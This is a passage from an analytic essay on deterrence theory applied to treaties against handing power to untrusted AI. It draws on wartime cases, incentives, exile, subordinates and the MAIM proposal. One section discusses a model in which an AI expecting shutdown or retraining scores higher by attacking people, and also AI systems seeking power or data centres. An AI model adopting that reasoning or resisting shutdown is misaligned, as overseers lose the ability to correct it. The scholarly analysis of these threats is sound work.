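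Nobody can be sure what would have triggered a launch, because the coalition stopped on 28 February without marching on Baghdad. But if the wider version is right, Saddam's restraint depended on his survival, and an advance on the capital could have ended that restraint within days. The decision to launch might also have fallen to a missile officer who no longer knew whether Saddam was alive.

A government could similarly arrange for an AI to take control of the air defences if the capital fell. A treaty should therefore forbid such arrangements while the government still has something to lose. If the rule applied only when control was transferred, a threat would come too late to deter the government.

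### Germany in 1945

Adolf Hitler had much less left to lose than Saddam. The Allies demanded unconditional surrender, and by early 1945 their armies were closing in from both sides. Hitler had no intention of being taken alive, and killed himself on 30 April. Yet Germany never used its nerve agents, the deadliest chemical weapons in the world. It had made about 12,000 tonnes of one of them, tabun, and loaded much of it into shells and bombs.

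The Allies' threat against using gas was explicit. In May 1942 Winston Churchill announced that if Germany used gas against the Soviet Union, Britain would use its air power to spread gas over military targets across Germany. The next year, Franklin Roosevelt promised to retaliate in kind.

Fear of retaliation explains the earlier years fairly well. *War of Nerves* (2006), by the historian Jonathan Tucker, describes a May 1943 conference at which Hitler asked about the Allies' chemical weapons. Otto Ambros, a chemist and industrialist, replied that they could probably make tabun too, and in larger quantities. The Allies actually had no nerve agents, but Hitler appears to have believed Ambros, and deterrence depended on what Hitler believed. German cities had little protection from bombers and too few gas masks.

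Fear of retaliation is a weaker explanation for why Hitler himself did not use gas in 1945. That March he ordered the destruction of Germany's remaining industry and transport. He told Albert Speer, his armaments minister, that the German people had proved the weaker side and that there was no need to consider what they would need to survive. Someone who thinks this way has little reason to fear an attack on German cities. His generals had more to fear, because many of them expected to live in the country after the war. Speer testified at Nuremberg that sensible officers thought gas warfare insane given Allied air superiority, and that he had held back the raw materials for making the gas. Speer was on trial for his life and had good reason to exaggerate his part, although he did obstruct Hitler's demolition orders.

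Lack of means partly explains why Germany didn't use nerve gas in 1945. Its air force had little fuel and had lost control of the sky, and Soviet troops reached the main tabun factory early that year. But artillery could still have fired gas shells, and the army used scarce transport to move chemical munitions away from the advancing enemy.

Nobody has found a record in which Hitler says he refrained from using gas in battle because of a personal aversion to it. Writers often suggest this explanation because a British gas attack temporarily blinded him in October 1918, but it seems hard to test. He may have hated gas as a battlefield weapon, but he had no objection to killing with gas as such, since his regime murdered millions of people in gas chambers and vans.

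A simpler explanation is that by the time Hitler had almost nothing to lose, gas could not have saved him. Tabun would have killed many soldiers and civilians, but it would not have stopped millions of troops advancing on two fronts. It might have done more in June 1944. The American general Omar Bradley later wrote that even a light sprinkling of persistent gas on Omaha Beach could have cost the Americans their footing there. But at that time Germany still had cities, factories and some hope of a negotiated peace to protect.

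1945 is a poor precedent for a bargain with an AI, because leaders losing a war would be considering a system that promised to win it for them, or at least to get them out alive. Hitler's interest in new "wonder weapons" late in the war doesn't suggest that he would have refused such an offer.

As defeat neared, Hitler had the means to kill many more people in revenge, and some of his closest associates, including Joseph Goebbels, reportedly urged him to use gas. The historical evidence is inconclusive about why he didn't.

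### Russia in autumn 2022

In September 2022 Ukrainian forces broke through Russian lines in north-eastern Ukraine and threatened a large Russian force around Kherson, in the south. Vladimir Putin called up 300,000 reservists, declared Kherson and three other regions part of Russia, and said he would defend Russian territory with every means available.

American officials took this as a serious nuclear threat. According to Bob Woodward's *War* (2024), intelligence assessments that autumn put the chance of Russia using a tactical nuclear weapon at 50 per cent if Ukraine surrounded Russian troops at Kherson. In March 2024, David Sanger of *The New York Times* described a similar CIA estimate that the risk might reach 50 per cent or more if Russia's southern lines collapsed and Ukraine threatened Crimea. William Burns, then CIA director, said publicly in 2024 that there had been a genuine risk.

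In response, Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser, warned on television on 25 September that nuclear use would have "catastrophic consequences" for Russia, and said Washington had spelled these out in private. According to Woodward, Defence Secretary Lloyd Austin told his Russian counterpart in October that the United States would reconsider all the limits it had placed on its actions in Ukraine. China's leader, Xi Jinping, publicly opposed nuclear threats in early November. A few days later, Russia announced it was leaving Kherson, and its troops crossed the river in reasonably good order.

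Putin was not facing ruin, so this case does not show that warnings work on a desperate man. If he obeyed, he expected a humiliating retreat, followed by a long war that he could still hope to win with his new conscripts. Other countries could still threaten his army, his remaining trade and his relationship with China. The decision was his, and some observers thought a large enough defeat might cost him his office or his life, but his rule survived the retreat from Kherson without an obvious challenge.

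It is also unclear whether a nuclear strike offered an escape. Ukraine's troops were spread out, so a single small weapon might not have saved the front, and it could have brought NATO directly into the war. Putin had other options, including the missile campaign against Ukraine's power grid that he began in October.

Russia's restraint is weak evidence about whether the 50 per cent estimate was right. The estimate was for what Putin would do if his army collapsed or Ukraine surrounded it, and neither happened at Kherson. The warnings and Xi may have helped restrain him, but the orderly retreat may also have prevented the situation that would have tested the estimate.

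### Iran in 2026

Many commentators have described Iran's government as having nothing left to lose. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked the country, killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and called for regime change. The same day James Stavridis, a retired admiral and former NATO commander, said Iran's leaders were on "death ground", Sun Tzu's term for a place where an army must fight or die. He thought they might decide to "go big" (Fortune, 2026).

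Iran's leaders did escalate. After the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran retaliated with restraint and reportedly warned Washington before firing, according to New Lines Magazine's *Iran Strikes Back at the Gulf*. This time it hit nine countries in less than 24 hours. In CSIS's *Iran's War Strategy*, Mona Yacoubian describes how it then attacked airports, hotels, energy plants and data centres in the Gulf, and effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz, which carries about a fifth of the world's oil trade. Closing the strait also threatened Iran's own exports.

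The comparison with 2025 is useful because Iran still had many of the same weapons, while its leaders' prospects were much worse. It fits the idea that worse prospects make an actor bolder. However, Iran had also learned from the earlier war that restraint did not prevent another attack, and this may explain some of the change.

Cole Bucy, a former CIA analyst, argues in *Tehran is a Different Beast Now* (2026) that the leaders were very close to their floor. Bucy thinks the killings probably persuaded the survivors that they were "dead men walking", and that they now see aggression as their only chance to survive. Bucy infers this largely from their behaviour and admits that such work is "more often art than science". Using bold behaviour as evidence of desperation, and then explaining the behaviour by the desperation, risks circular reasoning.

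Other evidence suggests that Iran's leaders still saw a future. Clemens Chay of ORF Middle East called Iran "a regime with nothing to lose" in the first week of the war, but the same article mentioned reports that Iranian intelligence was secretly asking Washington for a way out. A government with nothing to lose would have had little reason to ask. In March, *Iran bets on endurance, energy disruption to outlast US, Israel* (Nakhoul, 2026) described Iran's strategy as a bet that it could outlast its enemies.

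Outsiders soon came to share that view. Arab News' *How long can Iran's regime fight on?* (2026) reports that on the first day of the war, 55 per cent of gamblers on the prediction site Polymarket bet that the regime would collapse by the end of 2027. By early June only 13 per cent did. These odds reflect the views of gamblers, not Iran's leaders, but they suggest that the regime's prospects improved as it fought on. An analyst who scored its baseline in March would have needed to score it again in June.

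It is much harder to say who decides. The new supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, was wounded in the strike that killed his father and his wife, and Bucy thinks power has moved towards the military hardliners around him. Chay adds that Iran had deliberately spread authority to junior commanders so that they could fight on without orders. Such a structure survives assassinations well, but it makes deterrence harder, because a foreign government may not know whom to threaten or whether the people who control the missiles will keep a promise made by their leaders.

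Iran still had things its enemies could threaten. The Jerusalem Post's *Inside Iran's internal crisis as Israel prepares for possible escalation* reported that Israeli officials had indicated they would answer an attack by destroying infrastructure that a collapsing regime could not rebuild. That threat is aimed at the country's future, so it works only on leaders who expect to be part of that future or who care about the people who will be. An article in Responsible Statecraft argues that money might have worked better. Iran signed a memorandum in June to end the war, and the article says Iran's leaders would have been less likely to return to fighting if even part of the $12 billion promised in the memorandum had arrived.

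Iran also held some things back. Its retaliation often matched what its enemies had done. Yacoubian notes that after Iran accused the United States of hitting a desalination plant, it attacked one in Bahrain the next day. *Iran war escalates to oil Hubs* (Coates Ulrichsen, 2026) describes how Israel struck plants that process Iran's natural gas on 18 March, and Iran hit energy sites in the Gulf within hours. Matching attacks like this is a form of bargaining, because it gives the other side reason to expect some relief if it stops.

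Iran had also not left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which it promised not to build nuclear weapons. Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) reported that parliament was still debating an exit in mid-November. On 23 November the head of parliament's national security committee said members were ready to pass an emergency law to leave, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Парламент Ирана готов в экстренном порядке принять закон о выходе из договора* (2026), but they had not yet passed it.

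Iran may have held back because, among other reasons, it feared heavier attacks, could not build a bomb quickly under bombardment, or wanted to keep the threat of leaving for bargaining. Trying to build a bomb also might not have saved Iran, because its enemies might have struck again before the bomb was ready. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026) finds that Iran's strategy of staying just short of a weapon ultimately made it less secure. Some Iranian leaders have drawn a different lesson. According to INSS's *From Nuclear Threshold to Nuclear Weapons?*, Ali Shamkhani, an adviser to Ali Khamenei, said in October 2025 that he would support building a bomb if he could return to the 1990s.

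A government that makes demands, however extreme, expects to survive long enough to benefit from them. In early December, while Iran was still attempting to lay mines in the strait and the United States was still blockading its ports, Iran had set out seven conditions for reopening the strait, according to CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war*. Its top security official called them non-negotiable.

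### How much the cases can prove

Hitler is the only one of these leaders who clearly had nothing left to lose. Sadat and Putin still had much to lose, Saddam expected to survive if he was careful, and Iran's leaders seem to have had more to lose as the war went on. Japan's leaders in 1941 compared their choice to surgery on a dying patient, but they too had a country and an empire to lose. So these cases are better evidence about actors in serious trouble than about actors facing ruin.

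The cases of Egypt and Iran give some support to the claim that threats are weaker against an actor whose situation is already bad. Egypt attacked a stronger enemy to escape a situation it found intolerable, and Iran dropped much of its earlier restraint after its enemies tried to destroy the regime. But in both cases, observers looked for desperation after the fact. Governments that suffered without acting are studied less, so we don't know how many there were.

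The cases of restraint are even harder to interpret. Iraq, Germany and Russia were not fair tests of whether a desperate leader will use a terrible weapon, because Iraq's regime survived, Russia's army did not collapse and gas could not have saved Hitler. Even three fair tests would be weak evidence, since three leaders who each had an even chance of using the weapon would all hold back one time in eight.

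In each of these cases, using the forbidden weapon would also have done little to save the leader who ordered it, while killing many people and bringing retaliation. The AI in Shulman's scenario offers its partners better weapons, a growing industry and perhaps safety from attack. If doomed leaders believed even a small part of that offer, they would have a reason to accept it, whereas Hitler had no comparable reason to use tabun.

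## Giving the actor something to lose again

The leaders who are losing the war can ignore threats because they gain almost nothing by obeying the treaty. The most direct remedy is to make obeying worth more. Other governments could offer to spare their lives, or to give them a house abroad, an amnesty or a share in whatever comes after the war.

Suppose the treaty's signatories make an offer that the losing state's leaders score at 50. The leaders see an even chance that the signatories will keep their word, and expect the same 10 points as before if they don't. Their baseline is now 30, halfway between the two. With punishment still 50 per cent likely, their break-even chance rises from about 5 to about 18 per cent. The table compares this with the effect of making punishment certain.

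| What the signatories do | Break-even chance, losing state | Break-even chance, doomed state |
|---|---|---|
| Threaten a punishment that is 50% likely | 5% | 0.5% |
| Make the punishment certain | 10% | 1% |
| Keep the 50% threat and add a half-believed offer | 18% | 15% |
| Make the punishment certain and add a half-believed offer | 30% | 26% |
| Keep the 50% threat and add a fully believed offer | 33% | 33% |

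Even a doubtful promise does more to restrain these two states than a certain punishment. It also makes punishment more useful. Making punishment certain adds about 5 percentage points to the losing state's break-even chance without an offer, and 12 with one. The AI also becomes less attractive. The losing state would have accepted a 90 per cent risk that the AI would turn on it, but with a baseline of 30 it accepts no more than 70 per cent.

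The offer should lapse for anyone who breaks the rule. In the table, leaders who try, fail and escape punishment can still take it up. If they lose the offer by trying, the losing state's break-even chance rises from 18 to 26 per cent, provided the signatories find out about the attempt.

All this depends on the leaders believing the promise. If they think it has only a one-in-ten chance of being kept, their break-even chance stays below 8 per cent.

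### Why such promises are hard to believe

The steps a government takes to make its threat believable also make its promise of restraint less believable. Pauly calls this the *assurance dilemma* in *When Do Threats Work?*, the introduction to *The Art of Coercion*. Moving bombers within range of a capital shows that a government is serious, but it also gives people in the capital reason to think the bombs will fall whatever they do. Governments tend to neglect the promise. Pauly counted the threats and assurances in American national security strategies since 1987 and found about thirteen times as many threats as assurances.

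In 2003 Libya's ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, agreed to give up his nuclear weapons programme, although he suspected that the United States and Britain would disarm him and then attack anyway. They had spent months reassuring him, partly by showing him how much their spies already knew, which gave him less reason to fear that a confession would bring new demands. Eight years later American and British aircraft helped to overthrow him, and rebels killed him. North Korean officials have since cited Libya as a reason to keep their own weapons.

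*The True Sources of Coercive Leverage* gives other examples of broken assurances. Russia invaded Ukraine, which had given up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its soil, and the United States brought back the sanctions it had waived under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. A desperate government would know this history. Still, Iran signed that deal only four years after Gaddafi's death, so a record of broken assurances doesn't make new ones impossible.

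One of Pauly's cases is South Africa, whose government saw little point in giving way over its nuclear weapons in the 1980s because it expected the sanctions against apartheid to continue regardless. A treaty's penalties for empowering an AI should therefore end when the offence ends, even if the government is still doing other terrible things. Politicians would find this hard to defend. From 2009 to 2019 the US Treasury added twice as many names to its sanctions lists as it removed. Pauly suggests making sanctions expire unless somebody renews them.

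Pauly also notes that the most reassuring threats lose their force once the target complies. A threat to bomb a particular data centre comes close to being this kind of threat, because the building is no longer worth bombing once the government has emptied it.

None of these measures protects the leaders from the army outside their capital. A third party has to stand between them and the victors. American, French and Italian troops did this in Beirut in August 1982, where Israel had besieged the Palestine Liberation Organisation (PLO), and thousands of PLO fighters got out safely. The United States had also given assurances about the safety of the Palestinian civilians who stayed behind. But the foreign troops left in the first half of September, and within days a Lebanese militia allied with Israel massacred hundreds of people, perhaps thousands, in the Sabra and Shatila camps.

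A demand for total surrender rules out a believable promise. The Allies announced such a demand in January 1943, partly to reassure one another that none of them would make a separate peace. It gave enemy leaders little reason to think that restraint would help them. In August 1945, after two atomic bombs and a Soviet attack, Japan's government still wanted a guarantee for the emperor. The American reply implied that he could stay for the time being, and Japan surrendered, though historians disagree about how much the reply mattered. Pauly finds that dropping a demand for regime change makes coercion more likely to work, but thinks this is because the target has less to give up rather than because it trusts the promise more.

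An offer can also come too late. In March 2003 President George W. Bush gave Saddam Hussein 48 hours to leave Iraq, as Bush later reminded reporters (transcript, The American Presidency Project), but Saddam stayed. The invasion force was already in place, and Iraqi officials had told visiting nuclear inspectors that war would come whatever anyone did.

### Exile and prosecution

Exile avoids part of the problem, because a leader who has left the country no longer depends on his enemies' restraint. Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines went to Hawaii, and Idi Amin of Uganda to a villa in Saudi Arabia. Krcmaric (2018), in *Leaders, Exile, and the Dilemmas of International Justice*, found that leaders responsible for mass atrocities once went into exile about as often as other leaders. Since 1998 they have been about six times less likely to do so. That year, governments agreed to create the International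 Criminal Court, and British police arrested Chile's former dictator Augusto Pinochet. Leaders responsible for atrocities now have reason to fear that they will be arrested and imprisoned even after going into exile. Gaddafi, whom the court had indicted, stayed and fought until rebels killed him.

Other things changed in the 1990s, so the timing doesn't prove that the courts caused the drop. Exile also still happens. Krcmaric listed Syria's Bashar al-Assad among the leaders who preferred to cling to power, but in December 2024, with rebels closing in on Damascus, Assad fled to Moscow. Russia does not belong to the court and had protected him for years. A doomed leader needs a host that can resist pressure to hand him over, and few countries can promise that.

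Drafters can't just drop prosecutions, because prosecutions seem to do some good. Krcmaric's book *The Justice Dilemma* argues that international justice both deters atrocities and prolongs wars. The prospect of losing the option of exile discourages leaders from committing atrocities, but it also gives leaders who have already committed them a reason to fight on.

An indictment can preserve some leverage if the court might lift it. Pauly cites research by Andrew Miller, who found that armed groups linked to people indicted by the court attacked civilians less at first, but returned to their earlier behavior when the indictments stayed in place. The UN Security Council can suspend a case for twelve months at a time, but this is a weak assurance for a leader, whose freedom would depend on a vote every year.

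Generous offers also reward people for being dangerous. If a leader can win a safe retirement by hinting that he might release an AI, others may do the same. A leader who is sure of a safe retirement may also start wars he would otherwise have avoided. Drafters could limit the damage by announcing the terms in advance and offering them to any defeated government that keeps the rule, whether or not it has threatened to break it. They could also refuse amnesty for dealing with the AI while offering it for other crimes.

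Victims of atrocities would still see the people responsible go free, and Krcmaric's argument implies there would be more victims. Someone who thinks the AI could kill everyone may accept these harms, but someone who thinks that danger is remote probably won't.

### Sharing the gains from AI

A government at peace may also expect ruin if it believes that a rival's AI will soon leave it defenceless. One proposal is for the leading AI powers to promise early to share both the wealth and the power that advanced AI brings. Money alone might not be enough, because many governments want to be able to refuse a stronger country's demands, and a yearly payment from that country doesn't enable them to do that.

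The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty rests on a similar bargain. Countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to build them in return for promises of access to civil nuclear technology and negotiations on disarmament. Most of these countries have kept their side. The nuclear powers still have their weapons more than fifty years later, and other members regularly complain about it.

With AI, the stronger side might have even less reason to keep its word. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies a standard model of why wars happen to conflict between people and AI systems. War destroys things that both sides want, so both should usually prefer some deal to fighting. But if one side is quickly growing stronger, it can demand better terms later, so the other side has little reason to trust the terms it gets today. Goldstein suggests capping the growth of AI capabilities. The model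 was first applied to wars between states, and the same problem arises when a country with a fast-improving AI promises to share it.

The leading country would therefore have to share early, and in a way it could not easily reverse. It could help to build data centres on its rivals' territory, or give those rivals a veto over the largest training runs. A veto is probably safer, because although data centres give a worried government something real to lose, an untrusted AI would ask for them if that government later collapsed.

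### Threatening what the leaders still value

Leaders who have given up on their own lives may still care about something else. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many officials and scholars doubted that this was true of terrorists. President Bush said in 2006 that they "cannot be deterred". The sceptics thought that terrorists were irrational, did not fear death, and had no territory to strike back at.

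The political scientists Trager and Zagorcheva replied in *Deterring Terrorism* (2006) that even highly motivated groups have political goals, and that powerful states can affect whether they reach them. They describe deterrence as a bargain, possible as long as the two sides' preferences are not exactly opposed. Their main case is the Moro Islamic Liberation Front, a separatist group in the southern Philippines. The Philippine and American governments accommodated some of its political aims, then threatened to withdraw these concessions if the group worked with al-Qaeda or al-Qaeda's regional ally, Jemaah Islamiah. The group signed a peace agreement in 2014, and five years later its chairman became the first head of a new autonomous region. But it always had a fair chance of getting part of what it wanted, so its case is weak evidence about people without hope.

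In *Deterring the Undeterrable* (2011), the political scientist Alex Wilner gives a broader list of what terrorists value, including popular sympathy, religious legitimacy, prestige and safe havens. Wilner argues that the 2001 attacks don't show that al-Qaeda was beyond deterrence, because the United States had barely tried to deter it. Osama bin Laden had watched American troops leave Lebanon and Somalia after attacks, and expected a limited response. Abu al-Walid al-Masri, one of al-Qaeda's own theorists, later called bin Laden a "catastrophic leader" for provoking a war that destroyed the Taliban's Islamic state in Afghanistan, so he evidently thought there had been something to lose. But Wilner's argument is difficult to test, because anyone can explain away a failure of deterrence by saying that nobody had threatened the right thing.

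For doomed leaders, the equivalent might be the survival of the nation or the party. Suppose they score their own execution at 0 but the break-up of their country at −50. If they expect the country to stay whole when they obey, and believe the signatories would break it up to punish a failed attempt, their break-even chance of success rises from 0.5 per cent to about 20 per cent.

Punishing a population for its rulers' acts is wrong and in many circumstances illegal, and the signatories might be unwilling to do it. It would be better to promise that if a government keeps the rule, it will leave an intact country behind. Neither the threat of punishment nor this promise would have worked on Hitler in March 1945, because by then he had stopped caring what the German people would need.

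A more basic objection from critics of deterring terrorists is that a government trying to destroy a group cannot also deter it, because the group expects destruction whatever it does. Pauly gives the example of President Barack Obama, who warned the Islamic State that it would have no safe haven if it targeted Americans, moments after describing how American forces were already hitting it harder than ever.

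Wilner replies that a state can deter an enemy from particular acts even while fighting it, as the coalition may have done with Iraq's chemical weapons in 1991. This is right about limited wars, but it doesn't help much when the enemy's leaders expect to die, unless they care about how they die or who survives them. Wilner also replies that a terrorist campaign involves many people besides the group's leaders, including financiers and friendly governments, and that a state can threaten them without trying to destroy them. This second reply holds even if no threat can deter the leaders.

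### The people who carry out the order

A doomed leader can't put an AI in control of an air defence network without help. Engineers have to connect the AI to the radars, officers have to release the weapons, and somebody has to keep the power on. Most of these people don't expect to be executed. They can hope to go home after the war, so other governments can still threaten them and make them offers.

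In October 1918, while the German government was seeking an armistice, its admirals secretly prepared to send the High Seas Fleet out for a last battle with the British. They were about to lose the fleet anyway, and some thought that losing it in battle would save the navy's honour. Their crews expected to be home within weeks. On 29 October, as rumours of the plan spread, sailors on several ships refused to obey, and stokers put out the fires under the boilers. The admirals called off the operation. The navy arrested hundreds of men. Sailors and workers in Kiel rose in their support, and by 9 November the Kaiser had lost his throne. The crews had refused without anyone needing to threaten them, because peace was close and they wanted to live to see it.

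Hitler's demolition order of March 1945 met similar resistance. Speer, the armaments minister, urged generals, regional party bosses and factory managers to ignore it. At the end of the month he persuaded Hitler to put him in charge of the demolitions, then used that authority to delay them. Much of this story comes from Speer himself. But managers, workers and local officials had their own reasons to hide the explosives, because they would need jobs, water and electricity after the war. The army still blew up a great many bridges.

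On 17 March 2003 George W. Bush appealed to Iraqi soldiers and officials, who could expect to outlive the regime. His father had addressed his 1991 threat to Saddam. In the 2003 speech, held by govinfo, the American government's document archive, Bush told them that "your fate will depend on your actions". He warned them not to destroy oil wells or obey any order to use weapons of mass destruction, and said that following orders would be no defence in court. He combined this threat with an assurance, promising instructions that units could follow to avoid attack.

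A few days into the invasion, nine of about 1,000 wells in Iraq's Rumaila oil field were on fire, according to NPR's *Teams Work to Douse Blazing Iraqi Oil Fields* (2003). In Kuwait in 1991, Iraqi troops had set fire to hundreds. It is hard to know how much the warning contributed to the difference. Coalition troops raced to seize the fields, which the Iraqis had mined. Saddam's former aides said that he expected to stay in power, so he may not have wanted to burn his own wealth. The warning about weapons of mass destruction was never really tested, because Iraq turned out to have no usable stockpile.

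Many Iraqi soldiers had no wish to fight anyway. DefenceTalk's *Why the Iraqi Resistance to the Coalition Invasion Was So Weak*, which summarises a RAND study by Stephen Hosmer, reports that most officers and troops deserted or did little fighting because they thought resistance was futile and were unwilling to die for Saddam. In May 2003 the occupation authorities dissolved the army, so officers who had stayed at home lost their jobs along with those who had fought. Officers in a future war might therefore doubt a foreign president who promises that their fate depends on their actions.

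Subordinates matter because an order that needs several people may well fail even if each of them would probably obey. If an order needs five people, and each independently refuses with a probability of 30 per cent, the chance that all five obey is 0.7 to the fifth power, or about 17 per cent. If threats and amnesties raise each person's chance of refusing to 50 per cent, the chance that all five obey falls to about 3 per cent.

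But refusals are rarely independent. If all five people follow the same general's lead, they may all obey or all refuse, and the order then succeeds 70 per cent of the time. A leader can also replace those who refuse. With one substitute available for each post, the chance that the order succeeds rises from 17 to about 62 per cent. And subordinates who have committed crimes of their own may face the same punishment as the leader. Threatening to prosecute them gives them a reason to stay with him, so an amnesty has to reach far enough down the ranks to give them a reason to leave.

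Suppliers and foreign patrons are often easier to deter, because they are further from the war. Trager and Zagorcheva expect ordinary threats to work on less committed supporters, especially early on, when an operation still needs money and equipment. Suppose a broker could make $10 million by smuggling AI chips to the losing state, but owns a legitimate business worth $500 million. A 2 per cent risk of losing the business would cancel the profit. A great power that backs the losing side also has plenty to lose, but it may be too strong to punish, or may believe that its client's defeat would be a disaster for itself.

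### Replacing the people who could refuse

AI weakens this safeguard because it can do the work of the people who might refuse. The stokers could stop the fleet in 1918 because men had to shovel the coal, and a German battleship needed a crew of about 1,100. A swarm of autonomous drones needs far fewer people. If software that always obeys takes over three of the five posts in the example, the chance that the order succeeds rises from 17 to 49 per cent. If it takes over four, only one officer still has to obey, and the chance is 70 per cent. AI could also help the leader watch the remaining staff and find out who is wavering.

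Training AI systems to refuse unlawful orders might restore some of the protection. But the order here is to give an untrusted AI more power, and an AI that wants power has no reason to refuse.

The human safeguard is therefore strongest before the handover, while the government still needs technicians to install the AI and officers to give up their controls. Once the AI runs the drones and the data centre, an amnesty for engineers may come too late. A government that automated its forces in peacetime might have few such technicians and officers left by the time it faced defeat.

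### AI systems that expect to be shut down

An AI system might have nothing to lose. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that companies have strong reasons to switch off or retrain a system whose goals differ from theirs. If the system pursues its goals strategically and expects this, the threat of further penalties won't deter it. They model the conflict as a game in which people and the AI each get 3,000 points if they leave each other alone. If one attacks and the other doesn't, the attacker gets 5,000 and the victim nothing, and if both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side therefore scores higher by attacking, whatever the other does. A promise not to shut the system down wouldn't solve this, because people could later break it. Salib and Goldstein would instead let such systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages. An AI might then earn computing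 power by finding a cure for a cancer, and over time such trade could become worth more to both sides than a successful attack.

Salib and Goldstein accept that granting AIs rights would stop working if an AI could defeat people with almost no loss to itself, or if people had nothing left that it wanted to buy. Even in their best case, each side does better to attack if it expects the other to. Goldstein's point about shifting power also applies, since an AI that keeps getting stronger may not stick to terms it accepted when it was weak. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, warn that a rogue system would have different motivations from people's and "might be impossible to deter or threaten". Granting these rights would also directly conflict with a treaty against empowering untrusted AI, because a system with its own money could buy chips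 and hire people. Salib and Goldstein would withdraw the rights from any AI that used its wealth to become more dangerous, but somebody would have to notice in time and still be strong enough to withdraw them.

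## Where proposed AI rules depend on threats

The enforcement section of a treaty often lists measures ranging from a formal complaint to the use of force. These measures differ in how they work as well as in severity, and some have no effect on a government facing ruin.

A drafter can check which clauses would still work against the doomed leaders in the earlier examples by labelling each one as punishment, deterrence by denial or denial of capability. The drafter can cross out the punishment clauses, because those leaders have almost nothing left to lose. Deterrence by denial works only if the leaders would expect to fail about 199 times in 200. Denial of capability still works if somebody can carry it out before the AI takes control.

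One treaty clause can belong to all three categories. Suppose a treaty lets its members bomb any data centre that a government hands to an untrusted AI. The clause threatens punishment if the government's leaders value the data centre for reasons unrelated to the AI. It is deterrence by denial if they expect the bombs to fall before the AI can save them. It becomes denial of capability only when the bombs hit the right building in time. Doomed leaders will ignore the punishment and may gamble that the bombers will arrive too late. Against them, the clause's effectiveness depends on whether the signatories can reach the building and are willing to try.

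### How MAIM divides the work

The best-known AI proposal built on threats is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), from *Superintelligence Strategy*. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that the first country with a *superintelligence*, an AI far better than people at almost all intellectual work, could dominate every other country. They expect a country's rivals to sabotage its superintelligence project before it succeeds. They argue that if every government expects this, none will openly bid for dominance.

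The threats form an escalation ladder. Rivals start by spying on a project, then secretly interfere with it, for example by spoiling the training of a new model. They then move to open cyberattacks and strikes on data centres, and finally to broader hostilities, including attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Starting low gives the other side several chances to back down.

Spying deters nobody by itself, but every later step depends on it. The threat of sabotage or strikes against an AI project is deterrence by denial, and a successful attack denies the capability itself. Attacks on other targets are punishment. In *Refining MAIM*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), David Abecassis expects sabotage to delay a project rather than end it. A threat large enough to outweigh the expected gains from the project would therefore have to involve attacks on other targets,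 and MAIM would rest mainly on punishment.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, quote and answer a related objection from three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr. The objection is that a state loses its AI programme whether it gives the programme up or refuses and suffers sabotage. In the break-even formula, failure then leaves the state at its baseline. Its break-even chance is zero, however secure it is, because it loses nothing by trying. The resources used in the attempt change this a little. If the state values them at 2 points, the secure state needs a 20 per cent chance of success before it will try, and the losing state needs about 2 per cent.

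MAIM is only one part of the strategy. Its threats are meant to deter superpowers, which have a lot to lose. For "rogue actors" such as terrorists, Hendrycks and colleagues rely on limiting capability, mainly by keeping advanced chips and model weights away from them.

This division sorts actors by type, but a rational great power can fall into ruin within months. Germany was a great power with a world-class chemical industry, and it still had its nerve gas when its leader stopped caring what happened to the country. A great power that collapsed under MAIM would likewise still have its data centres, because the controls on capability were designed for other actors.

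Hendrycks and Khoja come close to conceding this. They write that countries with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, might prefer to start a preventive war if they lost hope of disrupting their rivals' projects or stealing their models. They blame this danger on the race to superintelligence rather than on MAIM, and they may be right. But threats of sabotage will not restrain a government that is ready to start a war against a stronger nuclear power because it has lost hope. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) suggest in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that weaker states that are losing ground might similarly be tempted to hand nuclear decisions to machines. They mention as a precedent the Soviet "dead hand", a system for launching missiles if the leadership had been destroyed.

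### When second place means ruin

Rivals will risk a war to sabotage an AI project only if they think coming second would be a disaster. That fear makes their threats more believable, but it also makes it hard to deter a government that suspects it is losing.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper in game theory, compares this situation with the Cold War. A state thinking about a nuclear first strike could always wait instead, and waiting was fairly safe as long as both sides could retaliate. Let *p* be the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, *D* the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and *I* the cost of the strike itself. The strike makes sense only if the prize is worth at least

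[I + (1 − p)D] / p

With D at 100, I at 1 and p at 10 per cent, the prize would have to be worth 910, so even a very ambitious state would wait.

The paper models a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Waiting isn't safe for the follower in this race. If the leader controls its AI, it dominates the follower completely, and if it loses control, both are ruined. Changing one number in the nuclear example shows how much this matters. Suppose the state expects to suffer the same damage of 100 if it waits. It should then strike even if winning is worth nothing, because striking brings an average loss of 91 and waiting brings a certain loss of 100.

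All this assumes that the leader's advantage would be overwhelming. Wildeford and Delaney doubt this in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. They note that China was only about six months behind the United States when they wrote, that it could probably steal American models, and that countries could protect their nuclear forces well enough to retaliate. If they are right, second place would be bearable, so great powers would be easier to deter and would have less reason to sabotage one another.

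### Whether rivals could see enough

Abecassis tests MAIM against seven conditions for successful deterrence. The first three concern the red line. It must be impossible to do the forbidden thing without crossing the line, and rivals must be able to monitor the line and explain it clearly. The state making the threat must be able and willing to carry it out. The threatened harm must outweigh what the target could gain, and the target must weigh harms and benefits when deciding what to do.

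Abecassis thinks the red lines are the main weakness. Hendrycks has proposed drawing one at a large fleet of AI systems doing AI research without human help, which leaves little time to react if such research moves quickly. Hendrycks and colleagues also expect the threat of sabotage to persuade rivals to accept inspections. But without those inspections, rivals may not be able to tell whether anyone has crossed the line, so the threat would be weak at first.

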